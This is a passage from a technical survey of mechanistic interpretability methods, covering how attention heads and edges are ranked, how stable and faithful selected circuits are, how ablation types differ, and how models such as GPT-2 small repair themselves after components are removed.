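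Whether to sort by signed or absolute scores depends on the purpose. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, select edges by absolute score. They note that taking the highest signed scores would give a circuit that performs the task better, but would discard components that matter because they reduce performance. The negative name movers are an example.

### Where to cut the list

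After ranking components, researchers must decide how many to keep. They have kept a fixed number, kept those scoring above a threshold, or looked for the smallest set that reproduces the behaviour well enough. Hanna and colleagues took the last approach with GPT-2 small, aiming to keep 1–2% of the 32,491 edges they count in the model while retaining at least 85% of its performance.

A cut is more trustworthy if it falls in a large gap between scores. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, prove a condition under which sampling error cannot change which components are above the cut. Suppose there are N components and n independent pairs, and each component's effect varies across pairs with a spread of at most ν, which plays the role of a standard deviation. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every average is within

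η = ν √(2 ln(2N/δ) / n)

of its true value. If the true scores on either side of the cut differ by more than 2η, the sample selects the right components. Li and colleagues state this for heads' direct contributions to the logits, but the argument works for any averaged score that meets the same condition.

For 144 heads, 1,000 pairs and δ = 0.05, the gap must exceed about 0.26ν, which is 0.13 for a spread of 0.5 logits. On the indirect object task with unrelated names, the TIE falls only from 0.113 at rank 20 to −0.024 at rank 128, so a gap that large near rank 26 is very unlikely. A cut in a smaller gap may still be right, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

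### How much the selection depends on the sample

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard measured this sensitivity in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact score across prompts was often about half the mean score. For gradient estimates of the same scores, it often exceeded the mean.

They then tested how this variation affects the circuits selected in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, on the indirect object, greater-than and subject–verb agreement tasks. For each bootstrap test, they drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. They reran the whole search on each dataset and compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of distinct edges across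 both. They also drew new datasets from the same prompt generators and paraphrased the prompts.

| What changed | Mean Jaccard index | Shared edges, if both circuits are the same size | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 0.561 | 72% | 0.440 |
| New dataset | 0.790 | 88% | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 89% | 0.150 |

The circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit gives a different answer from the full model.

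Méloux and colleagues conclude that a component's effect is highly variable and that averaging it over a dataset gives a fragile result. But averaging also reduces variation. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the standard error over 100 prompts is 5% of the mean. Strong edges should therefore still be selected after resampling, and most of the changes probably involve edges near the selection cutoff. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their index counts all edges equally, so a core set of edges could stay the same while the others change.

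It is also surprising that new datasets gave more stable circuits than bootstrap samples, because a bootstrap imitates drawing a new dataset of the same size. The paper suggests that the general mechanism is less sensitive to changes in the prompts than to sampling noise, but a difference between the set-ups, such as dataset size, could also explain the gap. The averages for paraphrased prompts are not fully comparable with the others because they exclude subject–verb agreement.

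Changing the method had a larger effect than changing the sample. On the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one version of the search summed the scores and replaced activations with their mean. Another took the median score and replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts. The first selected 28 edges and the second selected 10, with only three in common, yet their circuit errors were 0.19 and 0.20. On the indirect object task, the low overlaps are less informative because all seven versions selected between 3 and 12 edges, and each circuit disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts.

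Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the mean Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap samples, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. This threshold is strict for small circuits, because replacing one of eight edges lowers the index to 0.78. For a ranking, reporting how often each component is selected also helps distinguish components that are selected consistently from borderline ones.

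### Why single scores do not add up

So far, each component has been scored on its own, but a circuit is a set. Let L(C) be the loss from corrupting every component in set C during the clean run. For one component, this is the TIE. For two,

L(A, B) = TIE(A) + TIE(B) + xINT(A, B)

where xINT is the cross-interaction, the part of the joint loss that the single scores don't account for. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove the general version, in which the joint loss is the sum of all the TIEs plus one cross-interaction for every subset of two or more components.

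The familiar example of two components, with nothing else affecting the behaviour, gives these values.

| | Both are needed | Either is enough | Each adds half |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIE of A | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| TIE of B | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Loss from corrupting both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| xINT of A and B | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| INT of A | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The signs of the last two rows are easy to confuse. When both components are needed, the INT is +1 but the cross-interaction is −1. The INT is A's effect with its surroundings clean minus its effect with them corrupted. The cross-interaction subtracts in the opposite order, taking A's effect with B removed minus its effect with B in place. It is negative here because A has no effect once B is removed.

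The two numbers are exact opposites here only because B is the only component besides A. In a real model, the INT reflects the rest of the network, so it can have the same sign as a particular cross-interaction. The sign of a cross-interaction also depends on the patch. When both components are needed, restoring both recovers 1 and restoring either alone recovers 0, so the cross-interaction for restoring patches is +1.

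Measuring pairs is not always enough. If any one of three components can produce the behaviour, corrupting one or two of them doesn't change it. All the single effects and pairwise cross-interactions are then 0, and the entire loss of 1 from corrupting all three appears in the three-way term. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million cross-interactions, so researchers can't measure them all, but they can treat a group of heads as one component and measure how it interacts with another group.

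### Summed and simultaneous patches

Vig and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in their study of gender bias. They patched the neurons at the profession word, counting every coordinate of each layer's vector and of the word embedding as a neuron. They compared the sum of the effects of patching each neuron alone with the effect of patching all of them at once, which equals the total effect by definition.

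| Model | Sum of single effects | All neurons at once |
|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 6.8 | 130.9 |
| GPT-2 small | 4.0 | 112.3 |
| GPT-2 medium | 3.5 | 116.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.1 | 96.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.9 | 225.2 |

Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons reinforce one another's effects. But part of the gap between the neurons' joint effect and the sum of their individual effects comes from the outcome measure, the relative change in a probability ratio. Independent changes to a ratio multiply, and add up only on a logarithmic scale. Two patches that each multiply the ratio by 10 therefore have an effect of 9 each but 99 together.

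In GPT-2 small, an effect of 112.3 means the ratio is multiplied by about 113, and the natural logarithm of 113 is 4.7. Many small independent effects that sum to 4.0 would produce a similar logarithm. This is only a rough check, because the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms. The match is also worse in GPT-2 XL (5.4 against 2.9). Still, the difference between 4 and 112 can't be used to measure how strongly neurons interact.

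To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues patched attention weights on WinoBias, a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns. The sum of the heads' individual effects differed from the effect of patching them simultaneously by only 0.7% to 11.3%, so they concluded that heads work mostly independently. The total effect was also far smaller, at 0.25 in GPT-2 small, so effects measured as a ratio can compound much less.

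They also found that small sets of components could match the effect of patching everything. In GPT-2 small, ten of the 144 heads were enough, as were about 4% of the neurons. Many of the remaining components reduced the effect, so the small sets matched the full effect partly because the others' effects roughly cancelled out.

The architecture also makes the result for neurons less surprising. The prompts differ only at the profession word, so replacing the 768 coordinates of that word's embedding, which are 7.7% of the neurons, is guaranteed to turn one run into the other. Of the neurons that Vig and colleagues selected, 57% came from the embedding and the first layer.

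### When replacing everything costs less

The indirect object task shows how large a cross-interaction between groups can be. Vaidvanathan and colleagues corrupted different sets of heads in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 pairs with unrelated names.

| Heads corrupted | Loss in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Corrupting every head does less damage than corrupting the circuit alone. The same was true on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so a few extreme prompts don't explain it. Treating the circuit and the other heads as two components gives

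4.75 + 1.44 + xINT = 3.68

so the cross-interaction is about −2.5 (Vaidvanathan and colleagues report −2.52 from unrounded values). While the circuit is intact, corrupting the other heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44. After the circuit has been corrupted, doing the same thing raises it by 1.08. The other heads therefore help the model when the circuit works and push it towards the wrong name when it doesn't.

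A loss therefore can't be read as a share of the whole. Corrupting the circuit causes 129% of the loss from corrupting all the heads, though the circuit contains fewer than a fifth of them. Adding components to a knockout can also reduce its effect.

### Testing a ranking by its faithfulness

Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour survives when a researcher keeps a selected set and replaces everything else. In Hanna and colleagues' version, the model runs on the clean prompt, but every edge outside the set carries its value from the corrupted prompt. Edges inside the set carry whatever their senders compute during this run, which may differ from the clean value because the senders may receive some corrupted inputs. If m is the resulting outcome,

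faithfulness = (m − Y(x')) / (Y(x) − Y(x'))

A score of 1 means the set reproduces the full model's outcome, and 0 means it does no better than the corrupted prompt. The score equals 1 − L(outside)/TE, where L(outside) is the loss from corrupting everything outside the set. It therefore includes all the cross-interactions among the omitted components, such as the loss from omitting two heads that can replace each other. Vaidvanathan and colleagues report the raw loss instead, so their score of 1.44 for the indirect object circuit is in logits, and 0 would be best.

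Researchers test a whole ranking by keeping the top components at several cut-offs and plotting faithfulness against the size of the set. Suppose four components contribute +4, −3, +2 and +1 to the outcome and do not interact, so their total is 4.

| Components kept | Signed order (+4, +2, +1, −3) | Absolute order (+4, −3, +2, +1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
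| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The signed order has the larger area under its curve because it puts the harmful component last, but the absolute order's curve stays closer to 1 on average. Which ranking is better can therefore depend on whether success means a high score or a score near 1.

The first row shows another weakness. One component is perfectly faithful alone because the contributions of the other three cancel, even though each of them affects the outcome. A set that leaves out such components is faithful but not complete. Completeness is harder to test than faithfulness. Wang and colleagues removed the same random components from the model and the circuit and compared the two, reasoning that a complete circuit should still behave like the model. Hanna and colleagues point out that this test takes a lot of compute and that it is unclear which components to remove.

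Faithfulness scores far from 1 occur in practice. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, a 2024 study of how models process ambiguous sentences, selected features by the absolute size of their effects. One circuit in Pythia-70M had a faithfulness of 3.48, so its logit difference was more than three times the full model's, while a circuit in a Gemma model scored 0.07. Lowering the threshold moved faithfulness towards 1 slowly and unevenly, as it did with the absolute order above.

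### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

The score also depends on how the researcher replaces the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the circuit for the indirect object task. Wang and colleagues had found that it recovered 87% of the model's logit difference when they replaced whole heads with average activations and accounted for the token positions at which each head matters.

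| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Replace edges outside the circuit instead of whole heads | Higher, with a median well above 100% |
| Use activations from another prompt instead of an average | Lower |
| Ignore the circuit's token positions | Lower |
| Compute the average activations from more prompts | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt before averaging | Higher |

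The score was also higher when the two names appeared in one order than in the other. Scores for individual prompts varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. An average near 100% can therefore hide many prompts on which the circuit does much better or worse than the model.

Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's logit difference by the full model's, without first subtracting the value on the corrupted prompt from both, as Hanna and colleagues did. If the full model's logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted prompt, and the circuit's is 1.5, Wang and colleagues' formula gives 50% and Hanna and colleagues' gives 75%.

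Some of these choices have a right answer. Miller and colleagues argue that a circuit made of edges should be tested by replacing edges, and that a circuit tied to token positions needs a test that distinguishes between positions. Other choices depend on what the researcher wants to measure. Replacing a component's activation with zeros removes everything it contributes, including the part that is the same on every prompt, while using activations from similar prompts keeps that constant part. A researcher who wants the circuit to include the decision to output a name at all should use zeros, while one interested only in the choice between names should use an average over similar prompts.

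Miller and colleagues demonstrate this on a small Tracr model that computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its edges carries the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Setting the edge to zero breaks the model, but replacing its value with one from another input changes nothing. An earlier comparison had counted this edge as part of the correct circuit, and three search methods, which replaced activations with those from other inputs, had failed to recover that circuit fully. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement to define the correct circuit, and made all three methods score edges, each method recovered it perfectly.

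### Overlap is a poor substitute for faithfulness

Measuring a selected set's overlap with a known circuit is simpler than running the set, and earlier work often judged methods by overlap. But overlap counts every component equally, while a single missing one can break the circuit. On subject–verb agreement, Hanna and colleagues found that plain attribution patching gave completely unfaithful circuits until it could select 1,000 edges. Many of the selected heads had no selected input, so the researchers removed those heads and their edges, which left nothing when the method had selected only 100 or 200 edges. The other methods succeeded because they gave a high rank to the edge from the input to the first MLP, which the circuit needs to work.

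Hanna and colleagues also tested circuits on one another's tasks. Across all pairs of tasks, the proportion of components that two circuits shared correlated with faithfulness at 0.86. Most of this correlation came from the extremes, where circuits with almost nothing in common failed on each other's tasks and closely related circuits succeeded. Faithfulness was much less predictable when overlap was intermediate. For example, the circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming a word's category had a Jaccard index of 0.58 for their heads and MLPs. The category circuit scored 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't predict this difference. The category circuit was much larger, which may be why it transferred better.

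More accurate single scores did not always give more faithful sets either. On the indirect object task, circuits based on exact patching soon passed a faithfulness of 0.8, while those from two gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6. On the category task, however, a version of integrated gradients produced a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges, and exact patching did not. Hanna and colleagues warn that this gradient circuit may have scored well by omitting heads that work against the right answer. Exact patching measures each edge in an otherwise intact model, so it does not measure the effect of changing thousands of edges together.

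### Benchmark results

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) proposed a common test with four tasks and five models. Entrants to its circuit track submit either circuits of several sizes or a score for every component, and the benchmark measures the area under the faithfulness curve. Gradient-based attribution methods and mask optimisation performed best. Mask optimisation uses gradient descent to adjust a mask over the whole model, rather than scoring components one at a time. The aim is to remove as many components as possible while changing the output as little as possible.

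*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* describes a competition based on the benchmark, in which entries improved on single rankings mainly by combining several methods and by filtering out components with unstable contributions. The second result fits Méloux and colleagues' findings, since an unstable component may be selected only because of the prompts in the sample.

Ranking high on this benchmark is evidence that a method selects useful sets under the benchmark's replacement procedure, but not that the method's scores are accurate indirect effects.

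### Scoring sets instead of single heads

If single scores don't add up, researchers can score sets directly. There are too many sets to try them all, so researchers usually build one greedily by adding the component that improves the current set most, then measuring the remaining candidates again. Vig and colleagues did this for attention heads. Choosing ten of 144 heads this way takes 1,395 patched runs per prompt, compared with 144 for a ranking of single heads. They thought the method would take too much computation for neurons, so they ranked neurons individually and added them in groups of 96.

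Greedy search can still fail if it uses only one kind of patch, because its first step relies on single effects and so can miss the same components as a PIE or TIE ranking.

Li and colleagues avoid this by combining three measurements. Their prompts contain 200 copies of the symbols B and C, either 50 B and 150 C or the reverse. The outcome is the logit of "various" minus the logit of "successful". Neither answer is correct, and the researchers look for the heads responsible for the change in preference between the two counts. For each set of heads they measure:

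- **Removal:** how much of the change disappears when they set the heads' outputs to zero.
- **Recovery in both directions:** how closely they can reproduce the change by giving the heads their average outputs from the other count, first in low-count prompts and then in high-count prompts.

The joint score gives half its weight to removal and a quarter to each direction of recovery. Its maximum is 1, and it penalises overshooting. In the two-component example, it takes these values.

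| Set | Both are needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

Adding B raises the score in both arrangements, while adding an irrelevant head doesn't, so a greedy search finds both components. The search can still get stuck when three components are all needed. Any one or two of them score 0.75, so the search can't distinguish the next useful head from an irrelevant one.

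Li and colleagues applied the method to Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads. They shortlisted 192 heads by their direct contributions to the logits, reduced these to 48 by patching each one, and selected up to 12 with a greedy search. The table compares the joint scores of these sets with those of sets of the same size chosen by single-head recovery.

| Order of the symbols | Heads | Greedy joint search | Ranking of single heads |
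|---|---|---|---|
| All B first | 1 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| All C first | 12 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Alternating | 3 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Random | about 7 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

The joint search did better wherever the set had more than one head, but it optimised the same score used for the comparison. In every row except the last, the prompts for each count were also identical, so the evaluation reused the selection prompts. The random order is the fairest comparison, and the gain was still 0.08 there. In a separate comparison with eight heads, the joint search beat a simpler selection method, which appears to rank heads by their direct contributions, by only 0.006 to 0.039.

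Li and colleagues also checked the search by testing every combination of heads in small pools of eight. Adding a head lowered the joint score in between 17% and 31% of the cases they measured. The greedy choice never scored more than 0.043 below the best set of the same maximum size in its pool.

The selected heads had some effect beyond the artificial prompts. In one test, the model read 16 short reports, such as "the item is open", and answered whether more of them supported one state than the other. It was right 77.2% of the time. Li and colleagues then removed eight heads selected using only symbol prompts with "yes" and "no" as the answers. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers and 15.2 for heads selected on the reports. Li and colleagues caution that these heads might weigh the evidence or might only help the model write "yes"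 or "no".

They acknowledge several other limits. They intervened only at the last token, so they could not identify earlier steps or complete paths through the MLPs. A small set that works is not necessarily the only one or the smallest. The comparisons use equal numbers of heads but not equal compute, and selecting 12 heads from 48 requires scoring 510 sets. They also did not rank single heads from the same pool by the joint score, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from evaluating heads together and how much from using a better score.

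## Comparing the score with ablation

Researchers often check a ranking of indirect effects by ablating the top components, and the two results often differ. A component can have an indirect effect of 0 even though the model fails without it. Another can flip the answer when patched but leave it unchanged when removed, sometimes because other components compensate. But patching and ablation would differ even without this compensation, because they measure different quantities.

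### Five kinds of ablation

Ablation replaces a component's activation during a run, as patching does, and the kinds of ablation differ in the replacement value.

| Ablation | Replacement value | Question it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What if the component added nothing? |
| Mean | Its average over a set of prompts | What if it added the same typical value every time? |
| Resample | Its value on another prompt, drawn at random | What if it responded to an unrelated prompt? |
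| Counterfactual | Its value on the matched prompt x' | What if it responded to the corrupted prompt? |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | How well could the rest of the model do without this component's information about the prompt? |

Counterfactual ablation is the corrupting patch under another name, so the loss it causes is the TIE.

Suppose a component adds its value directly to the logit difference and nothing else responds to it. The mean is over equal numbers of clean and corrupted prompts, and each loss is the drop in the logit difference on the clean prompt.

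| Value on x | Value on x' | Loss, zero ablation | Loss, mean ablation | TIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The last three components have the same indirect effect, but zero ablation gives them losses of 2, 1 and 0. The component in the last row outputs zero on the clean prompt, so removing it changes nothing. Corrupting it still causes a loss of 2, because the patch inserts a harmful signal absent from the clean run.

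The component in the first row is equally active on both prompts, so its indirect effect is 0 in either direction, but such a component can still be indispensable. Suppose the logit difference is Y = gd, where g is 3 on both prompts and d is 1 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one. Then Y is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. Patching g changes nothing, but setting it to 0 makes Y equal 0 on both prompts, and the model can no longer choose between the names.

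Mean ablation also misses g if the mean is taken over the task's own prompts, because g's mean there is 3. Using the mean over ordinary text, where g might usually be close to 0, would reveal it. A write-up therefore needs to specify which prompts the mean was taken over, as well as the kind of ablation.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that ablating a component can harm the model's performance in two ways. It deletes the information the component carried about the prompt, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. The replacement value can make the model process the prompt as if it were a different one, or it can conflict with the other activations and give later layers an input unlike any in training. Li and Janson want to measure only the effect of deleting the information.

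Their method replaces component A with one constant, a\*, on every prompt:

a\* = the value of a that minimises E[L(model with A set to a, full model)]

L is a loss that compares the altered model's output with the full model's, and E is the average over the task's prompts. There is no formula for a\*, so it is initially set to the component's mean and then improved by gradient descent.

Zero, mean and resample ablation can't give a lower loss than a\*. Zero and the mean are constants, so the search for a\* includes them. Resampling uses a random value independent of the current prompt, so its expected loss is an average of the losses from different constants, which can't be lower than the smallest of them. The guarantee doesn't cover counterfactual ablation. A matched prompt shares most of its words with the original, so its activation still carries information about the original.

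Li and Janson compared the methods on the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, using the indirect object task. Their counterfactual prompts contained three unrelated names. "Counterfactual mean" is the average over such prompts. Wang and colleagues used this average for their original knockouts.

| Ablation | Loss from optimal ablation as a share of this loss (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
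|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation gives about nine times the loss of optimal ablation, and mean ablation gives about three times. The ranking of components also changes with the method, with zero ablation agreeing least with the counterfactual ranking and optimal ablation agreeing most.

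Li and Janson attribute all the extra loss from the other constant or random replacements to spoofing. Whether to discount that loss depends on what we want to measure. In the example with Y = gd, the best constant for g is 3, so optimal ablation gives a loss of 0. That is correct if we want to measure whether g carries information about the particular prompt, but zero ablation is better for measuring whether the model needs g at all. Neither optimal ablation nor indirect effects detect that need, which may partly explain why their rankings agree so well.

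### Why a patch can flip a decision that ablation leaves alone

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves how patching and ablation differ in an idealised model. The model makes a decision between A and B according to the sign of a margin. The margin is a sum of contributions, and c(x) is what one component contributes on prompt x. Activations come from a donor prompt and go into a run on a receiver prompt, so

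change from patching the component = c(donor) − c(receiver)

change from ablating the component = −c(receiver)

The patching score depends on the difference between the two prompts, while the ablation score depends on the component's activation on one of them. A component's score on one measure doesn't limit its score on the other.

Khemais then constructs a case in which patching any one component flips the decision but ablating any one doesn't. The numbers below are for two components.

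| Run | Component 1 | Component 2 | Margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver prompt | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | B |
| Component 1 removed | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | B |
| Component 1 patched | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | A |
| Donor prompt | +1 | +1 | +2 | A |

Someone who ran only the ablations would call both components dispensable. Someone who ran only the patches would call each of them sufficient.

Part of this disagreement comes from recording only the decision. Removing a component changes the margin by 0.5, which is half of its original size of 1. Patching one changes the margin by 1.5, which is half of the difference of 3 between the prompts. If each change were reported as a share of the relevant total, both experiments would credit each component with half, even though the raw changes differ.

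The proof rests on four assumptions:

1. Each component adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, multiplied by a number that depends on the prompt.
2. These directions span only a small part of the stream. Khemais includes this as a description of the model, and no proof relies on its size.
3. Removing a component leaves everything else unchanged.
4. The decision depends on the sign of a linear function of the stream.

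The third assumption rules out interactions, so every component's INT is 0 and no component can compensate for another. Khemais still obtains the pattern that researchers often attribute to compensation, in which patching a component has an effect but ablating it does not. This pattern is therefore weak evidence that other components compensated for the ablated one.

Khemais ablates components by removing directions from their output weights. For a single component, removing the same directions from its activation instead would give identical values everywhere in the network.

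Small transformers trained to look up the value paired with a key showed the predicted pattern. A marker indicated whether the prompt showed the key itself or a fixed substitute for it. In one network, patching the first layer's MLP flipped the answer on 85% of prompt pairs, but ablating it left 57% of answers correct. This fits the difference between contrast and level. Backup among several components does not explain it, because the search had found only one component that was sufficient on its own.

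The additive model was often inaccurate when several components were ablated together. Across 39 ablations in five networks, it predicted the altered network's answers less often when the measured interaction was larger (a Spearman correlation of −0.83). A cutoff that separated good predictions from bad ones in the first 14 ablations failed on the other 25, so the size of the interaction helps rank ablations by how accurate the predictions are likely to be, but doesn't give a reliable cutoff. These networks also lack the normalisation that language models apply before the logits, so the fourth assumption is exactly true for them but false for GPT-2.

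### Swapping and zeroing the same component

The same contrast between replacement and removal can change a ranking in a real language model. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, applied both to each layer's attention and MLP output in GPT-2 small, at the last token of factual prompts. For one run they set the output to zero, and for another they swapped in its value from a different prompt. They chose donors on which the model was about equally confident and its layers contributed similar amounts. Their scores are

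swap score = E[(Y − Y_swap)²] / 2Var(Y)

zero score = E[(Y − Y_zero)²] / 2Var(Y)

where Y is the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one.

The first MLP ranked 1st of the 24 outputs by the swap score, but 9th by zero ablation and 13th by AtP\*. In one case, replacing this MLP's output on the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with its output on a prompt about the Cologne Carnival moved "Yahoo" from 1st to 95th among the predicted tokens. Guo and colleagues conclude that components with a higher swap score carry content, while those with a higher zero-ablation score provide something the computation needs regardless of content.

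Most of the gap between the first MLP's swap score and its zero score could come from how the scores are calculated. Suppose a component's contribution has mean μ and variance σ² across prompts, and nothing interacts with it. Zeroing it gives an average squared change of μ² + σ². Swapping in the value from an unrelated prompt gives 2σ², because the swap removes one varying quantity and inserts another. If the mean is zero, the swap score is therefore exactly twice the zero score. The first MLP's ratio was 2.31. The sign of the difference still shows whether the contribution varies a lot relative to its average.

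The swap score depended on the choice of donor prompt. The first MLP's score fell from 0.214 to 0.081 when the donor expressed the same relation, such as ownership, but only to 0.172 when the donor had the same subject instead. The score for layer 9's attention output showed the reverse pattern, falling from 0.067 to 0.014 when the donor had the same subject. Guo and colleagues infer that the first MLP carries the relation and that the later attention retrieves information about the subject. A simpler cause may contribute to the MLP's result, since prompts about the same relation often end in the same word and the first MLP acts on the last token after only one layer of attention.

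### Two peaks in TabPFN

In TabPFN, the model that predicts from tables, ablating head 2 had its largest effect in layer 0, at 0.076 standard deviations, when the target was ab + c. Restoring head 2 after a shift in the input features had its largest effect in layer 6, at 0.228. When the target was the square of the sum of 50 features, ablating head 2 had its largest effect in layer 16. Restoring it had its largest effect in layer 13, where the effect was negative, so the clean activation moved the prediction further from its clean value. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* tentatively links the change in where ablation had its largest effect to the complexity of the task.

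Heads with the same number in different layers normally have separate weights, and the numbering within a layer is arbitrary, so the phrase "head 2" makes this result look more puzzling than it is. On the first task, one head mattered most when ablated and another mattered most when restored. GPT-2 small shows the same kind of disagreement.

Ablation removed a head from an intact run, while restoration added a clean value to a corrupted one, and the replacement values also differed. The head in layer 0 might give almost the same output before and after the shift, leaving little to restore. Or it might need other clean activations alongside it, like the induction heads in the indirect object task. Corrupting the head in the clean run would help separate these explanations. A small effect would make the first more likely, and a large one would make the second more likely.

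### What later components do after an ablation

Everything so far could happen in a model where later components didn't respond to the change, but in real models they often do. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) zeroed the three name movers of GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. The logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup name movers rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

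The backup heads were the first known example of this. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found it in whole layers on factual prompts, where ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate. It also found that late MLPs push down the most likely token. The compensation appeared even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and would have encouraged backups to form.

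Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the compensation for single heads on ordinary text. They define it as

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

where the direct effect is what the head itself adds to that logit. Suppose a head adds 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 after the ablation. The self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

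Rushing and Nanda replaced each head's output with its value on unrelated text, in several families of models, and found self-repair for many heads in the later layers. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token for the same head. It sometimes exceeded the head's original effect, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda argue that incomplete repair does limited harm to a search for important components, because a few components matter far more than the rest and will still stand out. The search is more likely to miss components whose effects are near the cutoff.

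The repair doesn't have to come from a component that takes over the lost work. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the division shrinks it less and every remaining contribution grows. If S and S' are the divisors before and after the ablation,

change in logit = (S/S' − 1) × logit + (S/S') × change in direct effect

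If a logit is 10, a head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ratio S/S' is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2% change in scale offsets 0.19 of the 0.5. On the tokens where heads had their largest direct effects, this mechanism restored about 30% of the direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda call the figure a rough indication because they had to limit each value to between 0 and 100% to get a usable average.

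Self-repair can also come from a later component that stops cancelling the head's output, as in the earlier example where head B subtracts what head A adds. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often account for much of this effect. In over 40% of the cases they examined in Llama-7B, the most active of these neurons made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect, though which neuron did so varied between prompts.

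The negative name movers in GPT-2 small behave similarly. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), these two heads account for 39% of the self-repair that follows ablation of the name movers. They contribute by suppressing the correct name less than before. A researcher who looked only for backup heads would miss this part of the compensation.

Why models repair themselves is unclear. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers may each improve a running guess at the next token. On this view, if an early head fails to do a task, the residual stream would still carry a signal that the task is undone, and a later head could respond to it. As support, they found that backup name movers start copying names when given the input that name movers normally get. But they note that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired, which is evidence against the idea. They also warn that some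 repair may be a side effect of ablation and reveal little about how the model normally works.

### Only some backup heads step in

If a backup head takes over from the name movers, its effect should grow when they are removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by corrupting the name movers as a group and measuring how the TIE of other heads changed.

| Head | Group | Change in TIE once the name movers are corrupted |
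|---|---|---|
| 10.2 | Backup name mover | +0.26 (from 0.05 to 0.31) |
| 11.2 | Backup name mover | +0.60 (from −0.36 to 0.24) |
| 10.6 | Backup name mover | +0.10 |
| 11.9 | Backup name mover | +0.07 |
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.10 | Backup name movers | At most 0.02 in size |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | +1.52 (from −1.25 to 0.27) |

Three heads contribute about the same amount with or without the name movers, so "backup" describes them poorly on this measure. Negative name mover 10.7 changes the most, which fits the finding in *Copy Suppression*.

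Gong and colleagues turned the same idea into a search for backups, which they call conditional co-ablation:

1. Ablate a candidate head in the intact model and measure the size of the change in the output distribution.
2. Ablate the name movers, then ablate the candidate as well, and measure the further change.
3. Subtract the first size from the second, and rank the candidates by the result.

With 141 candidates, this takes 284 runs per prompt. The ranking placed a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads did similar damage but lowered the ranking's figure to about 40%, so the result depends on which heads are missing.

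This success is less independent than it looks, because the backup heads were labeled using the same kind of knockout. It also doesn't contradict the table, since Gong and colleagues zeroed the heads and measured changes to the whole output, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues used corrupted activations and measured the logit difference. A head can also have only a small gain and still rank above most others.

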